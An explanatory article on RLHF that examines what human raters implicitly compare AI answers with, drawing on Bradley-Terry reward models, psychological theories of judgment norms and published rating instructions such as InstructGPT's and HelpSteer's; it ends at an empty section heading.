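# What People Compare AI Responses With When They Rate Them

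## Ratings, reward models and the missing comparison

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT train them partly on human judgments. People score the assistant's answers or pick the better of two, and developers use those judgments to change how the assistant answers and to check whether a new model is better than an old one. To judge an answer, raters need something to compare it with. "Good" might mean good for a chatbot or good by a professional's standard, and the people who write rating forms seldom specify which. Raters then choose their own comparison, and usually nobody records it.

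### From judgments to a reward

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt (the text a user sends) and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

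InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that came before ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the first step. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give many different answers to one prompt. In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and OpenAI trained the reward model on all of them. In the third step, which needed no people, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

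Each of those 36 pairs is a pairwise comparison, a choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. To turn such choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. In words: the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. In symbols, with r(A) and r(B) for the two rewards,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

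where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a simple picture of choice. The person perceives each answer's reward plus some random error and picks whichever total is larger; if the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the formula follows. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

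The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes no predicted choice. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, counts this as a convenience because one person may rate the same response differently from one day to the next, and comparing pairs does not require a steady absolute scale. But the zero point has no meaning until someone assigns one. Zeng and colleagues note that the data determine a unique reward only if the reward of some reference option is already known. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting all rewards so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. That choice carries no information about what the contractors had in mind while they ranked.

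A preference also ranks only the answers the rater was shown. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in such data is often not correct in any global sense, since every option may have been wrong.

The other way to collect judgments is the pointwise rating, which scores one answer on its own. The rating may be a thumbs-up or a number, such as the 1 to 7 scale that Ouyang and colleagues had contractors use to grade overall quality when they evaluated the finished models. Developers have also trained models on pointwise ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for the Meta AI chatbot that learned from "Love" reactions, which users could leave by pressing and holding a response. The label was 1 for a response with a reaction and 0 for one without. This reward model worked alongside a second one built on experts' pairwise comparisons and a third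 for safety.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers can reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, and Lambert says human preference applies mainly to style and to qualities that are hard to specify. AI judges also do some of the rating, and they need a standard of comparison as much as people do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, covers systems in which an AI judge picks the better answer in a person's place, though many developers keep some human supervision as a check.

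### Policy, value and advantage

Three terms from reinforcement learning help in stating the problem. The policy is the assistant's current way of answering, seen as a distribution over possible answers: for a given prompt it makes some answers likely and others rare. The value of a prompt is the average reward of the answers that the policy gives to it. The advantage of one particular answer is its reward minus that average:

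A(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and V(x) the value. (The general theory assigns an advantage to every step in a sequence of actions. For a single reply that receives a single reward, the whole reply can count as one action.)

Training algorithms use the advantage because raw rewards are a noisy training signal. If every answer to an easy question gets a reward between 8 and 9, a reward of 8 doesn't show that an answer should be reinforced. Lambert describes a simple way to estimate the average by sampling several answers to one prompt and comparing each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others. Suppose four answers get rewards of 6, 5, 4 and 3. The first has an advantage of +2 because the other three average 4, and the last has an advantage of −2 because the other three average 5. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely.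 As the policy improves, the average reward rises, and an answer with a reward of 6, once above average, eventually has an advantage of zero.

So the algorithm explicitly subtracts the policy's average score from each answer's score. A rater who marks an answer down because chatbots usually do better does a similar subtraction mentally, before the reward model receives the score.

### The reference alternative

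The reference alternative is the other answer, real or imagined, against which a rater judges a response. In a pairwise comparison, the other response on the screen is an obvious candidate, but in a pointwise rating there may be no other response in view. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes two sets of instructions for an AI judge that differ in whether they provide an answer for comparison. Both ask for a score from 1 to 10. One explains only that 1 is very poor and 10 is excellent, while the other supplies a high-quality answer and asks how well the new response compares with it.

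Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to recover a deposit from a landlord, and the quality of the answer is 6 out of 10. The ideal answer would be a 9, a housing lawyer's a 7, and a typical chatbot's a 4. A rater scores the answer from 1 to 7 by starting at the midpoint of 4, adding the answer's quality, and subtracting the quality of the alternative they compare it with. If they compare it with the ideal answer, the score is 4 + 6 − 9 = 1, the lowest possible. With the same opinion of the answer's quality, the rater would give it a 3 when comparing it with the lawyer's answer and a 6 when comparing it with the typical chatbot's.

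Real raters surely do not compute scores by such a tidy rule, but a formal model of feedback gives a similar result. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat feedback to robots as a choice from a set of options, some of which the person is never shown. In a pairwise comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. A reward or punishment looks like just a number, but they also treat it as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do, because earlier experiments had found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. The probability of a reward then has the Bradley-Terry form, with the expected behaviour in place of answer B.

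Nothing in the mathematics requires the hidden option to be a forecast. The lawyer's answer can stand there just as well. If one point of quality counts as one unit of reward, the tenant's answer fares as follows:

| Reference alternative | Its quality | Score from 1 to 7 | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal answer | 9 | 1 | 5% |
| Housing lawyer's answer | 7 | 3 | 27% |
| Typical chatbot's answer | 4 | 6 | 88% |

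Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody observes the choice set, a designer may guess it wrongly and infer the wrong reward.

A reference alternative differs from a criterion, though the two are easy to confuse. A criterion is a quality the rater judges, such as whether the advice on deposits is legally accurate or whether a layperson can follow it. Two raters can agree on every criterion and still give the tenant's answer a 1 and a 6, because the criteria alone don't determine how accurate or clear an answer must be to deserve a good mark.

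An anchor is a value or example seen beforehand that pulls a later judgment towards it. It need not be an answer. The psychologist Kahneman (1991) reported an experiment with Jacowitz in which students first said whether a quantity was larger or smaller than a given number, then estimated it themselves. High numbers generally produced higher estimates. Similarly, a rater who has just seen a colleague's mark of 7 may give a higher score. The reference alternative in the tenant example has the opposite effect, since a better one lowers the score.

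The concept closest to a reference alternative is an expectation, a forecast of what the assistant will write. In Jeon and colleagues' account of reward and punishment, the forecast is the reference alternative, but the two can differ. Someone who has used chatbots for years may forecast a mediocre answer about deposits, worth 4, but judge the actual answer against what a lawyer would have told them.

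### What depends on the comparison

Scores from different comparisons can end up in one training dataset as if they measured the same thing. One rater might compare the tenant's answer with typical chatbot answers and give it a 6. Another might compare a better answer to the same question, worth 8, with the ideal, worth 9, and give it 4 + (8 − 9) = 3. A reward model trained on these raw scores learns to prefer the worse answer. If one rater had compared both answers with the same reference, the reference would have cancelled out of the difference between the scores.

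*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots on signals from live use, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between kinds of task, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict ratings from the kind of task, without assessing the answer. Partly for this reason, the developers did not optimise their chatbots directly against these ratings and used them only as additional scores when ranking sampled answers. The ratios may well differ because people compare images and romantic role-play with different things. But the same pattern would appear if the chatbot were simply better at one of them, or if users in one setting pressed the rating button more readily, and the ratios alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

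Ratings used for evaluation can drift as chatbots improve. If typical chatbots improve from 4 to 6 over a year, a rater who compares answers with theirs will give the tenant's answer a 6 at the start and a 4 at the end. A chart of average scores could stay flat while every assistant on it got better. Developers can avoid this by naming the comparison, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they reported how often people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of another model. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of the time against plain GPT-3, and 71% against GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Readers can make sense of both figures because each is reported with the model InstructGPT was compared against.

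The clearest evidence of how much a missing comparison matters to human judges comes from a psychology experiment that had nothing to do with chatbots. In the experiment, by Grant and Kahneman, which Kahneman describes in the same report, 70 students saw three past scores for each of three people and then rated a new score on a seven-point scale from very bad to very good. In one case the new score was poor for that person but good for the group. Students told to compare it with the person's own record gave an average rating of −1.86, with zero as the midpoint, while those told to compare it with the group gave +1.73. Students given no comparison averaged −0.96, and their ratings had about six times the variance of either other set of students, which suggests that some judged by one standard and some by the other. This was one of the more extreme cases, and the students had both standards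 on the page, whereas people who rate a chatbot often have to recall one from memory.

There is much less evidence on chatbot answers themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers, for cases where one person had rated the same exchange more than once and given clearly different scores. They found 44. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to an identical exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered its help. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the annotator had no real preference about a greeting. A shifting reference alternative would also explain the scores, because the reply is as good as a greeting can be but offers very little compared with a useful answer. There is no record of what the annotator was comparing the reply with, so both explanations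 remain possible. The 44 cases were selected for their inconsistency, so they can't show how common the problem is.

Larger datasets help little here. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the more widely used ones. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a typical record contains the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one, and the usual analysis treats disagreement between raters as noise around a single fixed preference. Because the record does not include what each rater compared the answer with, the data cannot show whether two raters disagree about an answer's quality or agree about it but compared it with different things.

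## How people find a comparison when none is given

Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge a single thing when nobody tells them what to compare it with. They studied judgments of bets, waiting times, prices and potato chips rather than chatbot answers, so applying their results to raters always requires an extra assumption. But they have proposed fairly exact accounts of where a comparison comes from and how it changes a score.

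### Norms that form after the event

Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued in *Norm Theory* that people often compare a new thing with cases it brings to mind when they encounter it, rather than with a standard they already had.

A stimulus, such as an answer on a screen, activates a few representations in memory, perhaps half a dozen at most, some more strongly than others. Many are memories of similar cases, and others are alternatives that the person makes up on the spot. Kahneman and Miller give the example of Marty, who loves his aunt and is prone to emotional displays. An observer may be surprised that Marty doesn't cry at her funeral, even if he rarely cries and nobody else there is crying. The observer has no memory of Marty in tears and has to imagine it.

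These cases, remembered and imagined, make up the evoked set. Each has a value, usually slightly blurred, on attributes such as accuracy or length. For each attribute, the activations at each value add up to a curve, which is the norm. Kahneman and Miller rescale the curve so that its peak equals 1. Its height at each value then measures how normal that value is.

Suppose the tenant's answer about the deposit brings to mind several chatbot answers of quality 4, with a combined activation of 3, and a lawyer's answer of quality 7, with an activation of 2. Leaving the blur aside, quality 4 has a normality of 1 and quality 7 a normality of 2/3. If another lawyer's answer of quality 7 then comes to mind, with an activation of 1, the normality of quality 7 also rises to 1, while that of quality 4 stays the same. If these were probabilities, raising one would have lowered the other, because probabilities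 must sum to 1. A norm is therefore different from a forecast, although any forecast the person made beforehand goes into it. Someone who expected nothing in particular can still be disappointed by an answer once better ones come to mind.

The alternatives that a stimulus brings to mind keep some of its features, which Kahneman and Miller call immutable, and vary others, which they call mutable. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people read about a Mr. Jones who died when a truck hit his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left work earlier than usual. The readers then completed the thought "If only ...". Of the completions that mentioned the route or the time, over 80% changed the unusual detail back to the usual one. By analogy, a rater who finds a joke in an otherwise ordinary answer may compare that answer with a version without the joke.

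Kahneman and Miller also separate category norms from stimulus norms. A category norm forms when someone names a category. To understand the sentence "Jane owns a small dog", a listener needs a norm for the size of dogs, which may depend on whether Jane lives on a farm or in a New York apartment. A stimulus norm forms around the particular thing being judged. One example describes Ms. Z, who is 26, has a master's degree in geography and earns $33,000 a year. Most readers in 1986 had probably judged her salary as high or low by the end of that description, though few knew what young geographers earned. Kahneman and Miller report that they and some of their friends admitted their own incomes had influenced the judgment.

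A form that asks only for a score from 1 to 7 leaves the rater with a stimulus norm, meaning whatever comparisons the answer itself brings to mind. A form that asks how the answer compares with other chatbots' answers names a category, which is quite effective at keeping other things out of the comparison. Naming the category works less well if it is done late. Parducci found in 1956 that people judging a series of stimuli adjusted quickly when told it would include more extreme ones, but hardly at all when told it would leave some out. Brown and Reich told people to judge each weight only against weights of the same colour, which had little effect once people had got used to the whole set. If raters behave similarly, it would be easier to get them to compare a response with a lawyer's answer than to stop them comparing it with the chatbot they use at home.

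### Two answers, two norms

Because a stimulus norm depends on the stimulus, two options rated on the same scale can evoke different norms. Kahneman and Miller give an example from Slovic, who had people rate the attractiveness of a bet on a 20-point scale. One group rated a 7/36 chance of winning $9 and gave it 9.4 on average. Another group rated the same bet with an added 29/36 chance of losing 5 cents, and gave it 14.4 even though it is strictly worse. Kahneman and Miller's explanation is that the possibility of a loss is an immutable feature, so a bet that has it evokes other bets with possible losses, and 5 cents is a small loss by comparison. The first bet instead evokes other bets that can't lose, and a modest chance of $9 is unremarkable among those.

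Raters may compare two answers to the same prompt with different alternatives. Suppose a tenant asks two chatbots for legal advice. One declines but politely refers the tenant to a housing charity, while the other gives full advice with one wrong deadline. If raters treat the decision to decline as something that couldn't have been different, they compare the polite reply with other refusals, most of them less helpful, and rate it well. They compare the full advice with other full advice and mark it down heavily for the wrong deadline. The refusal could then get the higher score even if every rater would rather receive the flawed advice.

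This extrapolates from ratings of bets. It holds only if raters see an answer's form as part of what the answer is, as people apparently see the possibility of loss as part of what a bet is. Raters must also rate the answers separately, because the oddity in ratings of bets weakens or even reverses when one person rates both kinds of bet in a row.

The attributes that vary within a norm also get too much weight. In an experiment at the University of British Columbia, people chose about equally often between a 31/36 chance of $3 and a 7/36 chance of $13, yet they rated the first bet 12.1 and the second only 6.5. Kahneman and Miller suggest that people hold the prize fixed, because it is the more central feature of such a bet, and imagine other chances of winning it. More generally, they propose that when people rate something in isolation, the less important and more changeable of two attributes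 has an outsized influence. For a chatbot's answer, that attribute could be tone or formatting, if raters hold the substance fixed and imagine other ways of putting it. A reward model trained on such ratings would then give style more weight than people do when they choose between two answers.

### From a comparison set to a number

Norm theory is less specific about how a set of comparisons becomes a score. An older account, Helson's adaptation-level theory, holds that people judge a stimulus by its distance from a weighted average of earlier ones. Recent, frequent, intense and personally involving stimuli weigh more. Experience from outside the task also counts, so people rarely call a 5-gram weight heavy, whatever else they lift in the experiment. Consistent with this account, *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* (2018) reports that people judged a given proportion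 to be higher when the proportions they saw were generally lower. Their judgments also depended on how spread out the proportions were, which an average does not capture.

Parducci's range-frequency theory, from 1965, uses more of the comparison set, meaning all the cases that affect the judgment. In the notation of *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a study of satisfaction with payments, the judgment J is

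J = wR + (1 − w)F.

The range value R is the item's position between the lowest and highest cases: R = (x − min) / (max − min). The frequency value F is based on the item's rank among the N cases, counting up from the lowest: F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1). The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and *theories of contextual judgement*, a set of notes on these models, puts it at about 0.5.

Take the tenant's answer, with its quality of 6, and place it in two comparison sets of six answers each, counting itself:

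| Comparison set | Range value | Frequency value | Judgment with equal weights | Distance from the set's plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.69 | +1.2 |
| 2, 6, 7, 8, 8.5, 9 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.39 | −0.8 |

Both sets run from 2 to 9, so the range value is 4/7 in each and the whole difference comes from rank. Converted to a scale from 1 to 7, the same answer gets about 5.1 among weak answers and 3.3 among strong ones. Adaptation-level theory predicts a shift in the same direction, as the last column shows. To distinguish the theories, an experimenter has to change an item's rank while keeping the average and the range constant.

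In *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014) showed each of 152 students a column of 11 waiting times for feedback on their work and asked them to rate how prompt the feedback would be at each one. Two of the columns ran from 9 to 63 days, averaged 36 days and included a wait of 23 days, which was the second shortest in one column and the fifth shortest in the other. Students were less dissatisfied with 23 days when it was the second shortest.

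The range of waits also mattered. In two other columns, the average wait was nearly the same, about 46.5 days. On a five-point scale, average dissatisfaction was 3.73 when most waits were near the long end of the range and 2.80 when most were near the short end. Both columns had the same 11 ranks, so the ranks on the page can't explain the difference in dissatisfaction.

These students could see every waiting time, like a rater who sees a whole batch of answers. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues didn't show students any waiting times. They asked 171 students how fast a university would have to return work to beat 90 out of 100 others, then 80 out of 100, and so on, and used the answers to reconstruct what each student believed about other universities. The beliefs varied widely. A tenth of the students thought the typical wait elsewhere was 40 days or more, and another tenth thought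 it was 9 days or fewer.

A student's satisfaction with promptness depended on where their own wait ranked among the waits they imagined. Once the analysis included that rank, neither the actual wait nor the average wait the student imagined elsewhere helped predict satisfaction, which counts against a simple adaptation-level account. The pattern was the same for how interesting the lecturers were, but much weaker for how easy it was to contact staff.

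Of all these studies, this one comes closest to a user rating a chatbot. Students had real experience of a service, answered a vague question about it, and had to supply the comparison themselves. But the result is a correlation, and satisfied students may have guessed that others wait longer. The result also applies to chatbot ratings only if raters have some idea of how the quality of other answers is distributed. Students could count the days they waited, but a rater probably could not say how good an answer about deposits must be to beat 90 chatbots out of 100.

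### Value as rank in a remembered sample

Range-frequency theory describes judgments without explaining how people compute them. In *Decision by sampling*, Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006) proposed that people draw a sample of values from memory and their surroundings, compare the item with each one, and count how many it beats. In this account, people have no internal scale of value. An item's subjective value is its relative rank, r = (R − 1) / (N − 1), where R is now the rank in a sample of N items. This is the frequency value from Parducci's formula, so the tenant's answer would get 0.8 among weak answers and 0.2 among strong ones.

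Stewart and colleagues chose this mechanism because people are good at telling which of two stimuli is larger and bad at estimating how large either one is. The mechanism also explains why each extra pound adds less subjective value, which economists usually just assume. In a sample of payments into British bank accounts, small sums far outnumbered large ones. Going from £500 to £1,000 therefore exceeds fewer additional remembered sums than going from nothing to £500, so £1,000 has less than twice the subjective value of £500. For chatbots, the same logic suggests that if most of the answers a rater remembers are middling, a small improvement to a middling answer would raise its score a lot, while a small improvement to an answer near the top would hardly raise its score at all.

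If people judge value by rank in a sample, changing what they have just seen should change what they want. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) describes a test in which shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50. Shoppers were more likely to choose the larger prize when more of the prices on their receipts fell between the two prizes.

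In *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin found several weaknesses in the earlier experiments. Some had changed range along with rank, and some had given the groups different test questions. Others relied on fitted model parameters that later proved unreliable, and the research group that ran those experiments withdrew its conclusion.

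Forsgren and colleagues fixed their design and analysis in advance. They recruited 1,020 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the 728 whose reported experience of the site matched the group they had joined. Participants made 60 choices between a safer and a riskier option, such as a 77% chance of $3.20 and a 60% chance of $4.00. Some saw mostly low sums and others mostly high ones, over almost the same range. Then everyone faced the same six choices. Simulations of decision by sampling predicted that people who had seen mostly low sums would take the riskier option more often.

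They did so 45.2% of the time, compared with 44.2% for people who had seen high sums. The Bayes factor was 0.082, meaning the data were about twelve times as probable under a model with no effect as under a model with one. For strength of preference, the Bayes factor was 0.079.

The description of the task did affect people's choices. People new to the site chose the risky option around 60% of the time when the options were jobs that might not pay, and under 30% of the time when they were gambles with similar odds and sums. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people may sample only from long-term memory, and that the word "job" may affect what they recall. Participants may instead have believed they could influence whether a job paid.

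Forsgren and colleagues limit their conclusion to choices between two options and call for replication. They also didn't record the order of the six test choices, so they can't rule out an effect that fades after the first choice. There is also contrary evidence from *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* (2020), in which decision by sampling best explained participants' behavior, according to the journal reviewers' summary.

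The failed prediction is less damaging for pointwise ratings. Forsgren and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which rank did seem to affect how people rated the attractiveness of single gambles. This may reflect how people use the scale rather than how much they value the gambles, but a reward model trained on raw scores would learn the shifted score either way. The test does count against the stronger idea that the last 60 answers change what a rater prefers.

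### Reconciling rank with range

Counting only wins ignores how far apart the answers are in quality, so it can't explain the range effects among the students. If the worst answer in the weak set above had a quality of 0 instead of 2, the tenant's answer would keep its rank, but its range value would rise from 0.57 to 0.67.

Brown and colleagues suggest that people judge rank within a distribution they infer from the cases they have seen, so the distances between those cases affect the estimated rank. For example, someone might estimate where a child of 140 cm ranks by height in a school class after seeing only two classmates, of 138 and 155 cm. The child is in the middle of the three, which gives a relative rank of 0.5. But heights usually follow a bell curve, and on the curve that best fits these three, the child's rank is 0.32, because several unseen classmates are probably between 140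 and 155 cm tall.

Bhui and Gershman (2018), in *Decision by Sampling Implements Efficient Coding of Psychoeconomic Functions*, reach a similar result from information theory. Coding values by rank makes the best use of a limited set of internal responses, but a rank based on a few memories is noisy. Blurring each memory reduces the noise. An answer only slightly better than a remembered one then gets partial credit for beating it, and the resulting ratings correspond to Parducci's mixture of rank and range.

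Their account also explains Parducci and Wedell's finding that range matters more, and skew less, when the scale has more categories. With few categories, judgments can be coarse, so there is less need for blurring. If this extends to chatbots, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating would depend more on a response's rank within the comparison set than a score out of 100 would.

Researchers haven't settled how people scale an option's value against the other options. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) found that scaling by the lowest and highest values fitted behaviour better than dividing by the surrounding values, but mispredicted behaviour for middling options. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (2025) proposes a rank-based sampling model to capture patterns that both rules miss.

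### Norms drawn from memory

The formulas so far assume the comparison set is known. In *Memory, Attention, and Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2015) built an economic model of how people draw it from memory. Their main example is a traveller who sees the price of water at an airport. On a first visit, the traveller mostly remembers prices downtown, so the airport price is a shock. An experienced traveller remembers prices at other airports and finds this one normal.

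In the model, the norm is an average of past experiences in which those most similar to the present situation weigh most and crowd out the rest. When only quality varies and the setting carries no information about it, the norm takes a simple form under certain assumptions about the distribution of past experiences:

qₙ = (q̄ + kq) / (1 + k),

where q is the quality of the new item and q̄ the average of past ones. The number k is larger for people whose past experience has been more varied. Valuation starts from the norm and then adjusts:

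V = qₙ + σ · (q − qₙ),

where the weight σ is small when the gap between item and norm is small, and large when the gap is striking.

Suppose two raters remember chatbot answers that average 4, and both read the tenant's answer, worth 6. One has seen every sort of answer and has a k of 1, so the norm is 5 and the gap is 1. If σ is then 0.2, the valuation is 5.2. The other has seen little variety and has a k of 0.25, so the norm is 4.4 and the gap is 1.6. If σ is then 1.5, the valuation is 6.8. (The values of k and σ are invented.) The experienced rater's judgment moves towards the norm, and the inexperienced rater's moves away from it. Psychologists call these effects assimilation and contrast. A reference alternative close to the answer can therefore pull the score towards itself, whereas the tenant example's simple scoring rule treated the alternative as something to subtract.

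The setting can change the norm even when it should be irrelevant. In Thaler's study, people said they would pay more for a beer to drink on the beach if it came from a resort than from a shack. Bordalo and colleagues argue that this is because the word "resort" brings high prices to mind. A chatbot's name at the top of the screen might also change the norm if it reminds raters of that chatbot's earlier answers.

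The model reproduces many findings, but most of them came from experiments others had designed for different purposes. *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation* (2023) notes that few studies have directly tested how well people's memories of specific events predict their evaluations. Applying the model to raters also requires changing one of its assumptions. Bordalo and colleagues restrict memory to a single good, so a bottle of water never brings soft drinks to mind. Under this restriction, a chatbot's answer would bring to mind only other chatbot answers, never a lawyer's. They say that recall could range more widely but don't develop the idea.

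### When people do not compare

Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *Consuming experience*, found that people often don't compare, at least while eating potato chips, although all of these accounts assume that they do. In one experiment, 45 Harvard students either ate chocolate or sardines and then potato chips, or only imagined doing so. They marked their enjoyment of the chips on a 143 mm line. Those who imagined eating expected to enjoy the chips far more after sardines (115 mm) than after chocolate (75 mm). For those who actually ate, the other food made no real difference (94 and 97 mm). The results were similar when the chips came first, and when the other foods were only sitting in a corner of the room.

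Morewedge and colleagues argue that comparing takes attention, and that eating uses it up. They tested this by making comparison easier. When the other food was also potato chips, people enjoyed the target chips less after a better brand (75 mm) than after a worse one (99 mm). Eating more slowly had a similar effect. People who ate a chip every 15 seconds were unaffected by the chocolate or sardines on the table, but those who ate one every 45 seconds enjoyed the chips much more beside sardines (108 mm) than beside chocolate (75 mm). The samples were small, and the key statistical tests in the five experiments had p-values between 0.026 and 0.05, so no single result is very secure. Morewedge and colleagues also warn that eating may absorb more attention than other experiences do.

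Norm theory can explain part of this. Chocolate lacks the features that make something a potato chip, so it shouldn't enter the norm for chips, whereas another brand of chips should. The effect of pace is harder to explain with the theory, because Kahneman and Miller say people recruit alternatives quickly and largely unconsciously.

Whether raters compare a chatbot's answer with anything may therefore depend on what else occupies them. A tenant who follows the advice step by step while filling in a claim form is absorbed in the task, rather like the people eating at a normal pace, and might rate the advice by whether the form got done. A paid rater usually has no claim to file and has to imagine how useful the answer would be to the person who asked, which is closer to imagining the chips than to eating them. If attention limits comparison, paid raters should compare more than users do,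 unless a long and difficult answer takes up all their attention.

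## What rating instructions tell people to compare with

Raters don't have to recall an answer to compare with if the instructions supply one. Some developers publish their instructions, usually in an appendix to the paper that describes the data. These instructions rarely name another answer as the standard. More often, the wording of a question or the label on a point of the scale implies one, so identifying the standard takes some interpretation. Published instructions also don't show whether raters followed them.

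### A customer assistant

Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions they gave contractors for the final evaluations of InstructGPT. It defines helpful, truthful and harmless answers and explains how to trade these qualities off. In borderline cases, contractors had to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help.

The question compares the outputs with each other. The customer assistant is only context, but it can change what seems good enough. People who ask a customer assistant about a deposit probably expect the main steps, a polite tone and perhaps the number of an advice line. They would expect more from a housing lawyer. The rating screen used the same context for single outputs and included a question about whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

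The overall score on that screen ran from 1 for "worst" to 7 for "best", but the labels didn't specify what to compare the output with. A contractor could have taken a 7 to mean the best of the outputs for that prompt, the best a language model could do, or the best anyone could do.

The excerpt also differs slightly from the standard used to train InstructGPT's reward model. Contractors prioritized helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues also revised the instructions during the project, so judgments in the same dataset may follow different versions.

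The instructions for a separate test of toxicity did name a comparison. Contractors read the start of a sentence, which could be rude or violent, and a model's continuation of it. They rated the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 2, then relative to what "you'd expect given the input", with −1 for less toxic than expected and 1 for more. A mildly rude continuation of a stream of abuse would get 1 on the first scale and −1 on the second. After an opening about gardening, the same words would get 1 on both. Contractors also rated plausibility from 1 to 7, according to how surprised they would be to find the continuation on the internet. The form therefore used three standards (a fixed zero, what the contractor expected given the input, and ordinary internet text), but each had its own score, so users of the data can tell them apart.

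### What the prompt asked for

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA in which about 1,000 annotators rated answers from 0 to 4. An answer earned a 4 for helpfulness if it was "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". A 2 meant that it missed the overall goal in some way, and a 0 meant that it was no use at all. The standard of comparison in this wording is a kind of ideal answer, one that completely fulfils the request.

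One worked example shows how closely this ideal depends on the prompt. A user pastes in a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains religious comments, yes or no. The reply "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same information gets a 3. The instructions mention an expert only in the scale for complexity of language, which describes an answer's style rather than its quality. The top mark on that scale goes to an answer that an expert could have written.

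*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor to this dataset, kept most of the wording but lowered the ideal slightly. An answer could now get full marks for correctness if it completed the task within the limits of the assistant's capabilities and intended use. Annotators skipped tasks that the models couldn't do, such as summarising a web page without internet access. An assistant asked who won a recent football tournament lost no marks if it correctly explained that its knowledge ended before the tournament. A rater who compared that reply with a search engine's would probably have given it a lower mark.

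Annotators in both projects saw two responses to each prompt. For HelpSteer2, they rated the two in sequence, because Wang and colleagues had found that this helped annotators calibrate their scores. The HelpSteer3 guidelines required annotators to justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other response. Annotators then chose the better response, and the strength of their preference had to match the gap between the two scores. They could call one response much better only if the scores differed by at least two points.

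This ban on comparisons applies only to what annotators write, so they can still compare the answers in their heads. Someone who has already decided that one answer is much better may even adjust the two scores to leave the required gap. The ban removes comparisons from the written justifications, where a researcher would otherwise look for them.

### The rater in the user's place

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, gave raters more freedom by letting them use whatever criteria they thought important. Crowdworkers saw a prompt and two responses, imagined that they had sent the prompt themselves, and rated from 1 to 5 how happy they would be with each response.

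How happy people are with an answer depends partly on what they hoped for. The instructions also told raters to check that they understood "how you expect the chatbot to respond" before reading the responses. "Expect" can mean predict, as when people expect rain, or require, as when a teacher expects homework on time. Hosking and colleagues may simply have wanted raters to understand the task, since some prompts ended in a heading such as "Summary:" that the chatbot had to complete.

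Several protocols from 2026 also put the rater in the position of a user, in different ways. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns assistants that remember facts about a user, participants chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a person and decided which response to a coding question served that person better, with explicit instructions not to judge correctness.

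*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares AI answers with real users' answers from a question-and-answer platform. The 100 annotators, all from one university, didn't know which was which and chose the one they would prefer to "like or endorse". Liking a post is public, and an obvious way to decide whether to like one is to compare it with what other people post. The same page asked which answer looked more like a real user's. Annotators had to treat the questions separately, but the first may well have brought typical posts to mind before they answered the second.

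### A knowledgeable reader

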